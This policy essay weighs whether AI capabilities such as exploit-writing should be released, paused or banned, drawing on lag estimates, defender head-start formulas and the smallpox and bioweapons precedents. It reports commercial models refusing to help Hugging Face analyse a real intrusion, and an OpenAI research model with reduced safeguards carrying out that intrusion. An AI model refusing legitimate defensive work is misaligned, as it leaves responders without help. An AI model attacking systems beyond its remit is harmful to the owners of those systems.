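Toner proposes using the time before a capability spreads, called the adaptation buffer, to prepare for it. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will be able to do with AI and ends when the capability is widely available.

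For cybersecurity, Toner suggests helping power companies and other critical services rework their security, building new AI abilities into widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, the suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing drugs that work against many viruses. Toner offers these as a sketch rather than as expert recommendations, and several don't use AI.

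One way to lengthen the buffer is to delay its end, for example by keeping new frontier models closed for months or years. Another is to start it earlier through better forecasts. AI companies already run trials that measure how much a model helps people with steps towards making a biological weapon. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices create known pathogens.

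Forecasting may be harder than this suggests. Z.ai admits in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 more than doubled the scores of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, on tests of exploiting software flaws. Both use the same base model, and all the improvement came from additional training.

That is a problem for the buffer because GLM-5.2 was already public, so other developers with enough skill and computing power might have trained it further in a similar way. Toner mentions the danger that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Delaying the next release would not help then, because attackers would already have the weights.

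Toner also warns that very fast progress could produce several new threats within a few years, leaving too little time to deal with any of them. Even a single threat could require changes that critical services can't make in time.

The argument doesn't cover loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human control. Toner is less confident that adaptation would work there, because people have experience with criminals who get better tools but not with machines more capable than themselves. The timing also differs, since defenders can prepare for misuse by studying a closed model before attackers have one like it, but a model could escape control while still inside the company that built it.

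### How long is the head start now?

Estimates of the lag behind closed models depend on which abilities researchers measure. AISI found in July 2026 that, on short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model released just under seven months earlier. AISI measured lags of six to ten months in 2025.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives Epoch AI's October estimate for the newer GLM-5.3. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives figures for individual models as of December.

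| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Leading models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

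The gap also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because nobody had released a better open-weight model in those 29 days. The gap grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model, then shrinks suddenly.

The head start from Mythos Preview also has no clear end date. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights about 20 weeks later. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models as capable as Mythos Preview had arrived. But on Barry's measure, GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind, which puts it level with models from early 2026, before the Mythos announcement, so it may not have fully caught up. Both could be right if GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits, as Mythos Preview can, but does so less reliably.

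All these estimates compare public release dates. Developers may have had their closed models for some time before announcing them. That would give their own security teams longer to prepare, but it wouldn't help outside defenders who didn't know the models existed.

### Can a stronger model beat a weaker one?

If the best models stay closed for a while, defenders could use them against attackers who have only last year's abilities. Toner thinks this can work to some extent, in some cases.

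A head start for defenders is most plausible in finding software flaws. If the defender's model finds every flaw the attacker's model can find, and finds them first, the defender could in principle remove them all. Project Glasswing was an attempt to do this with Mythos Preview.

Suppose the attacker's model can find 50 flaws in a system, and the defender's can find those and 40 more. If the system's owner installs fixes for 40% of the 90 without knowing which ones the attacker can find, the attacker will still have about 30 flaws to use. A defender's model that found 100 more flaws would not reduce that number unless the owner also installed a larger share of the fixes.

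The fixes can even help attackers who have weaker models. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 used published fixes to attack versions of Firefox that hadn't received them yet.

Defenders also need permission to use the stronger model. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into parts of the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The company then used GLM-5.2 on its own machines to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

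OpenAI's investigation found that the main attacker was one of its own research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. The defenders did much of their work with an open-weight model while more capable models refused to help. Nobody has measured how often such refusals happen, so this case doesn't show that open-weight models are generally better for defence.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Both points can be true, because a good defensive tool is easy to copy and could protect millions of systems, but only if their owners can deploy it as fast as attackers adapt.

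### From access to protection

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats resilience as part of managing AI risk. According to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, it divides safeguards into four layers:

1. Training the model to be safer.
2. Controlling how people can use it.
3. Monitoring it after release.
4. Making society more resilient.

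The developer of an open-weight model loses most of the second and third layers when it publishes the weights, and users can undo much of the first. Reducing risk therefore depends more on resilience. Tse and colleagues add that open weights can increase resilience by giving more defenders a capable model, but this lowers overall risk only if defence improves and spreads faster than attackers gain access.

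Access to a model is only the first step towards protection, because people still have to check the flaws it finds, fix them and install the fixes. Seven months into Glasswing, maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the open-source flaws reported to them.

Governments can help with the steps in between. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks reports of AI-discovered flaws, decides which are most urgent and sends them to the people who can act on them. It had begun taking in reports, but the announcement included no count of flaws fixed as a result.

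### When a head start works

Commey gives a formula for the chance that a head start succeeds. In the scenario it covers, a developer gives its model to selected defenders now and plans to publish the weights after t years. The head start succeeds if the defenders deploy their protection before the weights become public and before attackers obtain an equivalent model another way, such as by stealing one or using a foreign release.

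Let m be the rate at which defenders finish deploying and s the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute. The average times are then 1/m and 1/s years, so m = 4 means deployment takes three months on average. Commey assumes that the two times are independent and both rates stay constant. The formula follows in three steps.

1. The probability density for deployment at time u is m × exp(−mu).
2. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is exp(−su).
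3. Multiplying these and adding up the results for every moment from 0 to t gives m/(m + s) × (1 − exp(−(m + s)t)).

The first part of the result, m/(m + s), is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second part is the chance that somebody finishes the race before the weights become public.

In Commey's baseline, s is 0.95, so attackers need just over a year on average. That gives the following chances of success:

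| Average time to deploy | Two-week window | Six-month window | One-year window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (m = 1) | 4% | 32% | 44% | 51% |
| 4.8 months (m = 2.5) | 9% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 3 months (m = 4) | 14% | 74% | 80% | 81% |

If defenders take a year on average to deploy their defenses, even an endless delay succeeds only about half the time, because attackers often get a substitute first. If deployment takes three months instead, a six-month delay succeeds more often than a delay of any length would with the slower defenders.

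Speed makes up for a lack of time less well when the window is very short. The chance of success is then roughly m × t, so doubling the window helps about as much as doubling the speed. At m = 4, starting from a two-week window, doubling either one would raise the chance from 14% to about 26%.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. In Verizon's data, organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a known exploited flaw completely. If that were the only delay, m would be about 5.9 and a two-week head start would succeed about 20% of the time.

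Even 20% is probably too high for flaws that the partners had not yet discovered. A constant rate implies that some defenders finish on the first day, but in practice they would first need time to learn to use the model, find the flaws and write the fixes.

The value of s is also uncertain. Commey chose 0.95 as an illustration and warns that the lag between model releases isn't the same as the time a particular attacker needs. But if open-weight models keep arriving about six months after closed ones, s = 2 may be more realistic for cyberattacks. A one-year window would then succeed 32% of the time at m = 1 and 67% at m = 4. In Commey's more extreme case, where attackers need three months and defenders need two years, a one-year window would succeed 11% of the time.

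The formula counts a patch that arrives one day after public release as a failure, even though that patch could still prevent most later attacks. It therefore measures the chance of getting ahead of attackers, which is only part of what determines r.

### Whom does withholding delay?

Keeping a model closed can delay defenders more than attackers. A state intelligence agency might steal the weights or build its own model, while a volunteer who maintains an encryption library may have no alternative. In Commey's theoretical model, restriction gives skilled attackers an advantage in access if and only if they obtain substitutes faster than defenders do.

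In the baseline, defenders obtain substitutes at a rate of 0.70 a year, compared with 0.95 for skilled attackers. After one year of restriction, a skilled attacker has a 61% chance of having an equivalent model and a defender has a 50% chance. An immediate release would have given both access, raising the attacker's chance by 39 percentage points and the defender's by 50.

The result reverses if defenders already have better alternatives. With rates of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for attackers, release adds 22 points for defenders and 82 for attackers.

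These figures don't measure how useful the model is to each side. If it is five times as useful to the attacker as to the defender, release can strengthen the attacker more, even when the defender gains more access.

They also leave out less skilled criminals, who usually can't steal or build a model, so nearly all of their new ability comes from release. A government worried mainly about foreign intelligence services might reasonably support release, while one worried about ransomware gangs or lone terrorists might oppose it. Withholding a model does little to weaken a hostile state that already has an equivalent one, though it can still keep the model from everyone else.

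### Comparing four release policies

Commey combines these effects in a larger model that also includes the ordinary benefits of access, the downsides of delay and a one-time loss from a release that nobody can undo. Higher scores are better.

| Policy | What the developer does | Baseline score | Share of test cases in which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders first | Gives selected defenders the model, then publishes safeguarded weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
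| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes the weights now with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | Hosts the model or limits who can use it | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes the weights now with few safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The baseline result for "defenders first" assumes a delay of 1.72 years, which gives the best score. Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation, because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

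Safeguarded release does much better than minimally restricted release, even though skilled attackers can remove the safeguards. The baseline assumes that safeguards deter 62% of misuse by less skilled attackers and reduce the model's usefulness to defenders by only 13%. That reduction could be much larger for a defender facing refusals during an emergency.

The percentages in the last column come from 2,048 combinations of assumptions, so they aren't the probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of cases when the assumptions vary over a narrow range and in 32.3% when they vary over a wide one. In the quarter of cases with the least opportunistic misuse, it is best 2.5% of the time, compared with 38.2% in the quarter with the most.

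The ranking also depends on the size of the irreversible loss, which is 0.38 for a safeguarded release in the baseline. By Commey's equations, controlled access would rank above immediate safeguarded release if the loss roughly doubled, and above the defenders-first option if it roughly tripled. Delay reduces the loss only because later harm counts for less in the model. For a capability that might kill millions of people, the loss could be far larger than this even if the probability were small.

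The model is therefore more useful for showing what a policymaker needs to measure than for choosing a policy. Commey lists the main unknowns, including how quickly attackers get substitutes, how long defenders take to turn access into protection, and how many new attackers a public release would create. Without measurements of these, nobody can tell whether a claimed head start protected anyone or only gave a few companies early access. Developers also have financial reasons to prefer one policy over another. A company that sells access to a closed model profits from restriction even if the restriction does nothing for security, while a company that publishes weights may gain users while others bear the harm.

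### The rising cost of keeping others out

Giving defenders a longer head start requires keeping the capability from spreading, which becomes harder as the capability gets cheaper. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models people and organisations that compare the value of a capability with the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, more of them want it, so the authorities have more of them to watch. Controls can therefore weaken even if the law doesn't change.

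For example, suppose ten organisations would pay $100 million for a dangerous capability, 200 would pay at least $10 million, and 5,000 would pay at least $1 million. If watching each one costs $200,000 a year, the annual bill starts at $2 million. It rises to $40 million when the capability costs $10 million, and to $1 billion when it costs $1 million. (These numbers are illustrative.)

Sytsma concludes that export controls and limits on cloud computing can buy time but may not contain a capability permanently. They work mainly on organisations unsure whether the capability is worth its price. Commey points out that US chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights it has already trained.

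Governments can gain more time by using enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly as the number of potential users grows. Sytsma advises using that time to build defences, especially controls on the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the AI model has become common.

Toner's proposal to screen DNA orders fits this advice. A government could require checks at a limited number of suppliers, even if many people have a model that can help design a pathogen. The same approach is less promising for cyberattacks, because an attacker may need little more than a computer and an internet connection. Slowing AI models while guarding other inputs could therefore work better in biology than in software, which is useful because medical countermeasures arrive slowly.

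### Defenders who are left out

Small organisations may become vulnerable to open-weight models long before those models catch up with the frontier. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20 tasks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

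In one of ten attempts, however, Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of the risk to a large bank, but it is more worrying for a clinic with no security staff. Organisations like the clinic, which need the most time to prepare, may therefore be at risk soonest.

They are also less likely to receive early access, because developers choose partners they know and trust. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration makes misuse harder, but it takes time and may exclude people who lack the right credentials.

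In Commey's baseline, defenders have a reach of 0.48 under the defenders-first policy, 0.18 under controlled access and 1 under open release. If we treat reach as the share of people protected, a one-year window with a 70% chance of success and a defence that prevents 90% of harm has an r of 0.7 × 0.48 × 0.9, or about 0.30. Raising the reach to 0.9 would raise r to 0.57. These figures exclude protection that arrives late.

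Open-weight models can help some of the people left out. Tse and colleagues note that defenders can run these models on their own machines, keep sensitive data private and adapt the models to languages that large companies neglect. This could be especially valuable in poorer countries. But defenders who can download a model may not be able to run it. The developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips, far more than a small hospital could afford.

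For many small organisations, the best protection would come through their suppliers. A clinic doesn't need its own AI model if the company that makes its software uses one to find flaws and installs the fixes automatically. Poorer countries may also need outside money and technical help, particularly for old equipment that no longer receives updates.

Tse and colleagues argue that whether a model is safe enough to release depends partly on how resilient society is. But a developer can't publish weights only in countries with good defences. A release that would cause tolerable harm in a country with well-funded hospitals and security teams might cause much more harm elsewhere, so a developer that considers only its home country could badly underestimate the risk.

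Commey suggests tying a defenders-first release to specific achievements, such as tested patches, protected equipment and support for organisations that couldn't install the fixes alone. Commey also wants emergency responders to have a suitable model ready before an attack, either on their own computers or through special access to a closed one. That would have helped Hugging Face, which had skilled staff but the wrong permissions. A small hospital would also need to be able to call someone who knew how to use the model.

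## Choosing between a ban and a pause

A head start helps defenders only while governments or developers hold the capability back, which they can do with a pause or a ban. Defensive technology affects the choice between the two because it changes how much harm a mistaken release would do and gives reviewers something to check.

### Why defence favours a pause

Good defences reduce the harm from ending a pause by mistake. In the worked example, a reviewer who releases a harmful capability with no defence in place causes a net loss of 450, because the later benefit of 50 comes with 500 of damage. If a defence that costs 10 removes 90% of the damage, the same mistake causes a net loss of 10.

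A pause can also be set to end when defences reach a measurable level. A regulator can count how many hospitals have installed a patch, whereas nobody can say exactly when "AI is safe". If the pause lasts until 95% of hospitals have installed the patch, supporters and opponents can both see how close it is to ending.

A ban gives up benefits that defence could have made safe, including some that are themselves defensive. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the example of automated tools that find software flaws. For years these tools have worked at a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Attackers could use them too, but defenders had better access to their own systems and made the tools a standard part of security. A permanent ban would have taken the tools away from defenders, who made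 the best use of them.

### How pauses fail

Competition can end a pause early. A company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government may fear that a rival state will get ahead. Under this pressure, the law's default matters a lot if reviewers can't agree. A law that expires after two years would then allow release, while one that lasts until reviewers certify a defence would keep the restriction in place and be harder to defeat by stalling.

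Promised defences may also never arrive, as the long search for an HIV vaccine shows. If a pause has a fixed end date, people would face the release without the defence. If it ends only when the defence is ready, it may last forever and effectively become a ban.

A developer may use the promise of a defence as an excuse to release a capability early, arguing that researchers need it to build a countermeasure. The developer may then publish it whether or not anyone has the money or intention to build one.

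A ban also sets a clearer norm. If an inspector finds a banned product, the company has committed a violation and can't claim, as it could under a pause, that it is preparing for the day the pause ends. Investors also have less reason to fund a banned product, since it may never be legal to sell.

Finally, reviewers can't correct a mistake after a release that kills everyone or spreads beyond any countermeasure, as mirror bacteria might. A pause could still work for such dangers, but only if lifting it requires evidence that the danger is absent.

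### Does it help that governments can repeal a ban?

Governments can reverse a ban, unlike a release. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of US limits on exporting encryption software. The government opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software, but court rulings and executive action eventually removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

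In the worked example, the ban had a value of 0 because it never ended. Suppose instead that the government has a 50% chance of repealing the ban in time to gain the later benefit of 50 if the capability proves harmless, and that it never repeals a ban on a harmful capability. The ban is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 50 = 20. With no defence, it beats the pause once the lapse probability exceeds 0.22, rather than 0.44.

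That is a substantial improvement, but it depends on the government repealing bans only when it should. A ban that a new government can quickly repeal gives less protection against a harmful release. Repeal can also come too late for people who needed the benefits. Patients may never know that a withheld medicine would have cured them, so they are unlikely to campaign for repeal.

A ban is easier to repeal than a released capability is to recall, which is mainly an argument against release. It is a much weaker argument for choosing a ban over a pause, because a pause also keeps the capability from getting out and requires someone to review the evidence. A pause that continues unless reviewers decide to end it provides most of the protection of a ban.

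### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which took effect in 1975, shows that a ban and defensive work can coexist. In Article I, as reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, states promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban depends on purpose as well as on the agent, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

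The Biological Weapons Convention has unlimited duration, though a state can withdraw in response to extraordinary events (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Biological Weapons Convention*). Its members meet every five years to review how it operates. These reviews don't make the ban a pause, because they consider how well it works, not whether it should end.

Defence can strengthen such a ban. A government that can treat its soldiers and citizens after a biological attack has less reason to build biological weapons of its own, and other governments have less to gain by cheating.

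But the treaty also shows that competition can undermine a permanent ban. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. The BWC has no inspection system to catch such cheating, and its exception for protective work makes cheating harder to recognise, since a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can need the same microbes and equipment.

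Even a permanent ban needs regular work to keep up with technology. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are still negotiating over compliance and verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that talks in August made progress on a way to review new science, but states remained divided over controls on transfers of materials and technology. Negotiators had five days left to finish their recommendations for a review conference in 2027. UNIDIR's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) says measures to strengthen the treaty must also cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture.

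The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a better model for banning weapons than for banning the release of a general-purpose tool. A state can give up biological weapons and lose almost nothing of peaceful value, but an open-weight AI model may help one person attack a hospital and another protect it. A treaty that forbids only the attack would not stop a criminal who has already downloaded the model.

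### The last smallpox stocks

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century. The last natural case was in 1977, and a year later a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died after the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory. By the mid-1980s, WHO had brought all known stocks together in two laboratories, one in the US and one in Russia.

WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) describes the first attempts to get rid of the smallpox virus stocks. In 1990 an expert committee recommended destroying them by the end of 1993. After that date passed, the committee proposed June 1995. The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states make decisions, then chose June 1999, subject to a final decision. In a 1998 survey, 74 of the 79 countries that replied favoured destruction and one opposed it, although more than half of WHO's 191 members didn't reply.

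The stocks survived 1999 as well. The World Health Assembly's resolution *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised a "further, temporary, retention" for research and set no new date for destruction. The Assembly again decided against destruction in 2005 (Tanne, 2005, *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus*). In 2011 it put the decision off for three more years (MyJoyOnline, *Smallpox decision deferred again*). The 2024 Assembly endorsed keeping the virus, and the next review is due in 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

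The decision whether to destroy the virus stocks was almost the reverse of a pause on release. Destroying them was the irreversible step, and waiting preserved both the chance to study the virus and the danger that it might escape. In 1999, committee members who wanted to keep the stocks didn't want to rule out scientific discoveries that might become possible later, which is essentially a quasi-option value argument. Others on the committee were more worried about an escape.

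Defenders gained two smallpox drugs during the delay. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that the US approved tecovirimat, the first drug for treating smallpox, in 2018. In 2025, WHO listed a second drug, which Russia had approved in 2022, and noted that research on the smallpox virus had also helped in emergencies caused by mpox, a related disease.

It is less clear how much of this required live smallpox virus. A 2010 review for WHO found that the stocks served no essential public health purpose, according to *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026). In 2018, most of WHO's advisory committee thought live virus was unnecessary for developing safer vaccines beyond those already approved for study, but most thought researchers still needed it for drugs. A 2024 National Academies report described live virus as essential for checking whether vaccines,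 drugs and tests work, according to *Action Needed to Improve U.S. Smallpox Readiness and Diagnostics, Vaccines, and Therapeutics* (Lowry, 2024).

The two laboratories have had no known escape since WHO consolidated the stocks. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists inspections of the Russian site in November 2025 and the US site in April and May 2026. So the delay may have been worthwhile. But the lack of an accident so far doesn't show that the risk was small, because an unlikely disaster would probably not have happened yet.

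Smallpox is a discouraging example of how to end a delay. The 2002 resolution tied the new destruction date to a consensus about research results, without saying which results would be enough. After the first drug, the committee wanted a second that worked differently. It had a good reason, since doctors have seen resistance to tecovirimat in rare mpox cases that needed long treatment. WHO has also reported the committee's view that developing more drugs is not a short-term task. Each extension may have been reasonable, but no particular result would oblige anyone to destroy the virus.

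### How horsepox changed the debate

In 2014, workers at a US government laboratory found forgotten vials, six of which contained smallpox virus. Destroying the official stocks might therefore not eliminate the virus.

A Canadian team then raised a larger problem by recreating horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. It told WHO's committee in 2016 and published the work in January 2018. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency*, argues that the paper made it easier to recreate smallpox and so get around the strict controls on the two official stocks. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, accepts the concern is valid but doesn't think the paper made smallpox much more likely to return. WHO's committee noted that an expert group had already concluded in 2015 that synthetic biology had increased that risk.

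Before synthesis became possible, smallpox was close to a rare case of successful recall. People had eradicated the virus in nature and secured every known sample in two collections, so destroying those collections might have eliminated it. If somebody can recreate the virus, destroying the stocks removes less of the danger. The loss to science is also less final, at least in principle, though WHO's rules prohibit attempts to produce live smallpox virus from DNA.

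Synthesis therefore weakens an argument on each side. In practice, it seems to have helped those who wanted to keep the virus, because they could argue that defenders should continue testing drugs against a threat that might return. For this reason, the Assembly asked WHO's committee in 2016 to reassess research needs.

The horsepox work is also an example of a promised defence helping to justify a risky step. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, which helped to fund it, hoped to use horsepox as a safer smallpox vaccine. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, shows that the full benefit depended on four claims:

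- Modern smallpox vaccines descend directly from horsepox.
- Horsepox would make a safer vaccine than its modern relatives.
- Existing vaccines aren't safe enough.
- There is significant demand for a new one.

Even if each of the four claims had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 24%. Koblentz has serious doubts about the claims. Stockpiles already held newer vaccines that didn't cause the heart problems older ones did, and the US government, the only customer large enough to support development, had said it didn't want to fund another vaccine.

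Inglesby adds that the US Centers for Disease Control would have shared its own horsepox sample, and that the team could have studied the vaccine without publishing how to make the virus. Anyone who justifies a release by promising a defence should therefore have to show who will pay for the defence and why there is no safer way to get it.

### What the main positions assume about defence

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They call attempts to keep AI capabilities from spreading "brittle", because one technical breakthrough could make the controls fail. They think controls can gain a few months at most. Their proposals include security testing for schools and hospitals, rewards for people who report flaws, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They accept that restricting access might help briefly,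 and that evaluating models before deployment could give defenders time.

Their position assumes that ordinary policy can raise r quickly enough. They admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work, which requires many agencies to cooperate. The slow installation of software patches supports that worry. But if governments are too disorganised to improve hospital security, they may also struggle to enforce a lasting ban on AI models.

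*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, places much more weight on nonproliferation. It proposes that governments keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and requiring safeguards. It assumes that attackers have the advantage in some important areas, such as engineered pandemics and attacks on infrastructure that operators patch slowly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the US to stay competitive and don't want to halt AI in general. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter any state from using AI to seize dominance. The main difficulty with nonproliferation is that governments have to control far more people as a capability gets cheaper, which is why Helen Toner favours an adaptation buffer.

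Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of Bostrom's examples is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from simple materials. According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventing dangerous acts and at global governance.

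Under the hypothesis, defence against at least some technologies will be impossible or too late without those changes. This is a reason not to rely on past success, since good defences against computer worms are little evidence that we could defend against the next dangerous technology. But we can't use the hypothesis to decide which technologies to ban. The surveillance needed to stop every dangerous act could also help a government become a lasting tyranny, as Bostrom acknowledges.

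Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want a ban on developing more advanced AI. They believe superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if anybody built it with methods like today's. On the book's website, *Can a technology really be stopped?* argues that the ban could be narrow. People could keep current chatbots, and researchers could develop medical AI under supervision if it was not dangerously general. Governments could permit more if they had better ways to check how people use AI chips.

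For superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that r is close to 0. They support emergency switches in AI chips but don't expect them to solve the problem, because there may be no warning before a disaster. If they are right about the danger, most of their conclusion follows, and a better vaccine or firewall would not change it. The main dispute is therefore about whether they are right about the danger. They think people might one day find a safe route to superintelligence, so their ban could end, but ending it would require evidence about the AI rather than about society's defences.

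The campaign group PauseAI relies more directly on the offence-defence balance. Its *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* argues that attackers seem to have the advantage in cybersecurity, biology and unknown technologies, so people shouldn't build the AI that would help them. This argument is incomplete for cybersecurity, because slow patching is a good reason to delay a release, but a permanent ban also needs evidence that the harm remaining after patching would be intolerable.

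Dario Amodei wants to slow AI down without a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed legislation covering risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators based inside AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced work. One speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

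Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The proposals assume that a modest amount of extra time can make a large difference, and that AI will be one of the best tools for defence. This is more plausible for software than for biology. Ninety days is about twice the median time that organisations take to patch a known exploited flaw, but the first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days. (The wait is mainly meant to stop AI development from running out of control, so extra time for other defenders would be a side benefit.)

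### A decision procedure

The following steps combine these arguments with the earlier calculations.

1. **Check whether the developer could withdraw access.** If so, start with limited access instead of a release. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models. The company disabled them for every customer within hours, which would have been impossible with downloaded weights.

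2. **Look for harms that nobody could recover from.** There should be a specific way for the harm to happen, with enough evidence that independent experts can't dismiss it. If there is, ban the release, or ban creating the thing if creation alone is dangerous.

3. **Estimate r from defences that already exist.** Use a cautious figure, and make a separate estimate for the people with the least protection.

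4. **Compare the remaining loss with the benefits.** Let B₁ be the benefit lost by waiting, B₂ the later benefit, p the probability that the capability is harmful, and L the loss that remains after defence if it is. Release is better than a reliable pause that reveals the truth when L is less than B₁/p + B₂. In the worked example, this is 10/0.2 + 50 = 100.

5. **If release fails that test, ask what a pause would achieve.** Choose a pause if people could learn something important or improve a defence before the capability becomes available anyway.

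6. **If a pause would achieve little or probably wouldn't hold, compare release with a ban.** Release is better than a ban that holds when B₁ + B₂ is greater than p × L. Otherwise, choose the ban if it is likely to hold.

The terms of a pause need to be settled before it starts, and should include a measurable test, a review date, and a reviewer who doesn't profit from the result. The restriction should continue if the reviewer misses the date. To avoid repeating the smallpox delays, the reviewer should have to publish a decision at each review and say exactly what evidence is still missing.

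New evidence can then change the policy:

| Current policy | New evidence | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Users misuse the capability, or a safeguard fails | Withdraw access and repair the safeguard |
| Pause | Independent tests show that the remaining loss is low enough | Release |
| Pause | Somebody else releases an equivalent | Ask how much harm a second release would add |
| Pause | No workable defence is in sight, or the harm could be unrecoverable | Consider a ban |
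| Ban | The danger is much smaller than experts thought, or a strong defence becomes testable | Move to a pause with a review |
| Release | Attackers get around the defence | Build new countermeasures |

### Example: an AI model that writes exploits

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a closed AI model that can find software flaws and turn them into working exploits.

Most attacks would do serious but limited damage, and people could still respond, so there is no immediate case for a ban. The developer can start with limited access by giving the model to software makers, hospital suppliers and volunteers who maintain important programs.

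The existing defence is too weak for release. In the earlier estimate, a year's head start that reached 48% of defenders gave an r of about 0.30, while release in the worked example required 0.82. These figures are illustrative, and a real company would have to use its own, but a gap that large is a good reason to pause.

The pause probably can't last long. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to seven months on cyber tasks, so the company might schedule a review after four months. It could publish the weights if:

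- maintainers had fixed the serious flaws that the model found in an agreed list of widely used programs;
- at least 90% of the exposed machines in hospitals and power companies had the fixes;
- an independent team using the model failed in at least 95% of its attacks on a random sample of protected machines, including some in small clinics;
- owners had disconnected or replaced exposed devices that no longer received updates.

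If protection really worked that well, r would be about 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86, just enough to end the pause in the worked example. If only 80% of machines had the fixes, r would be 0.76 and the pause should continue.

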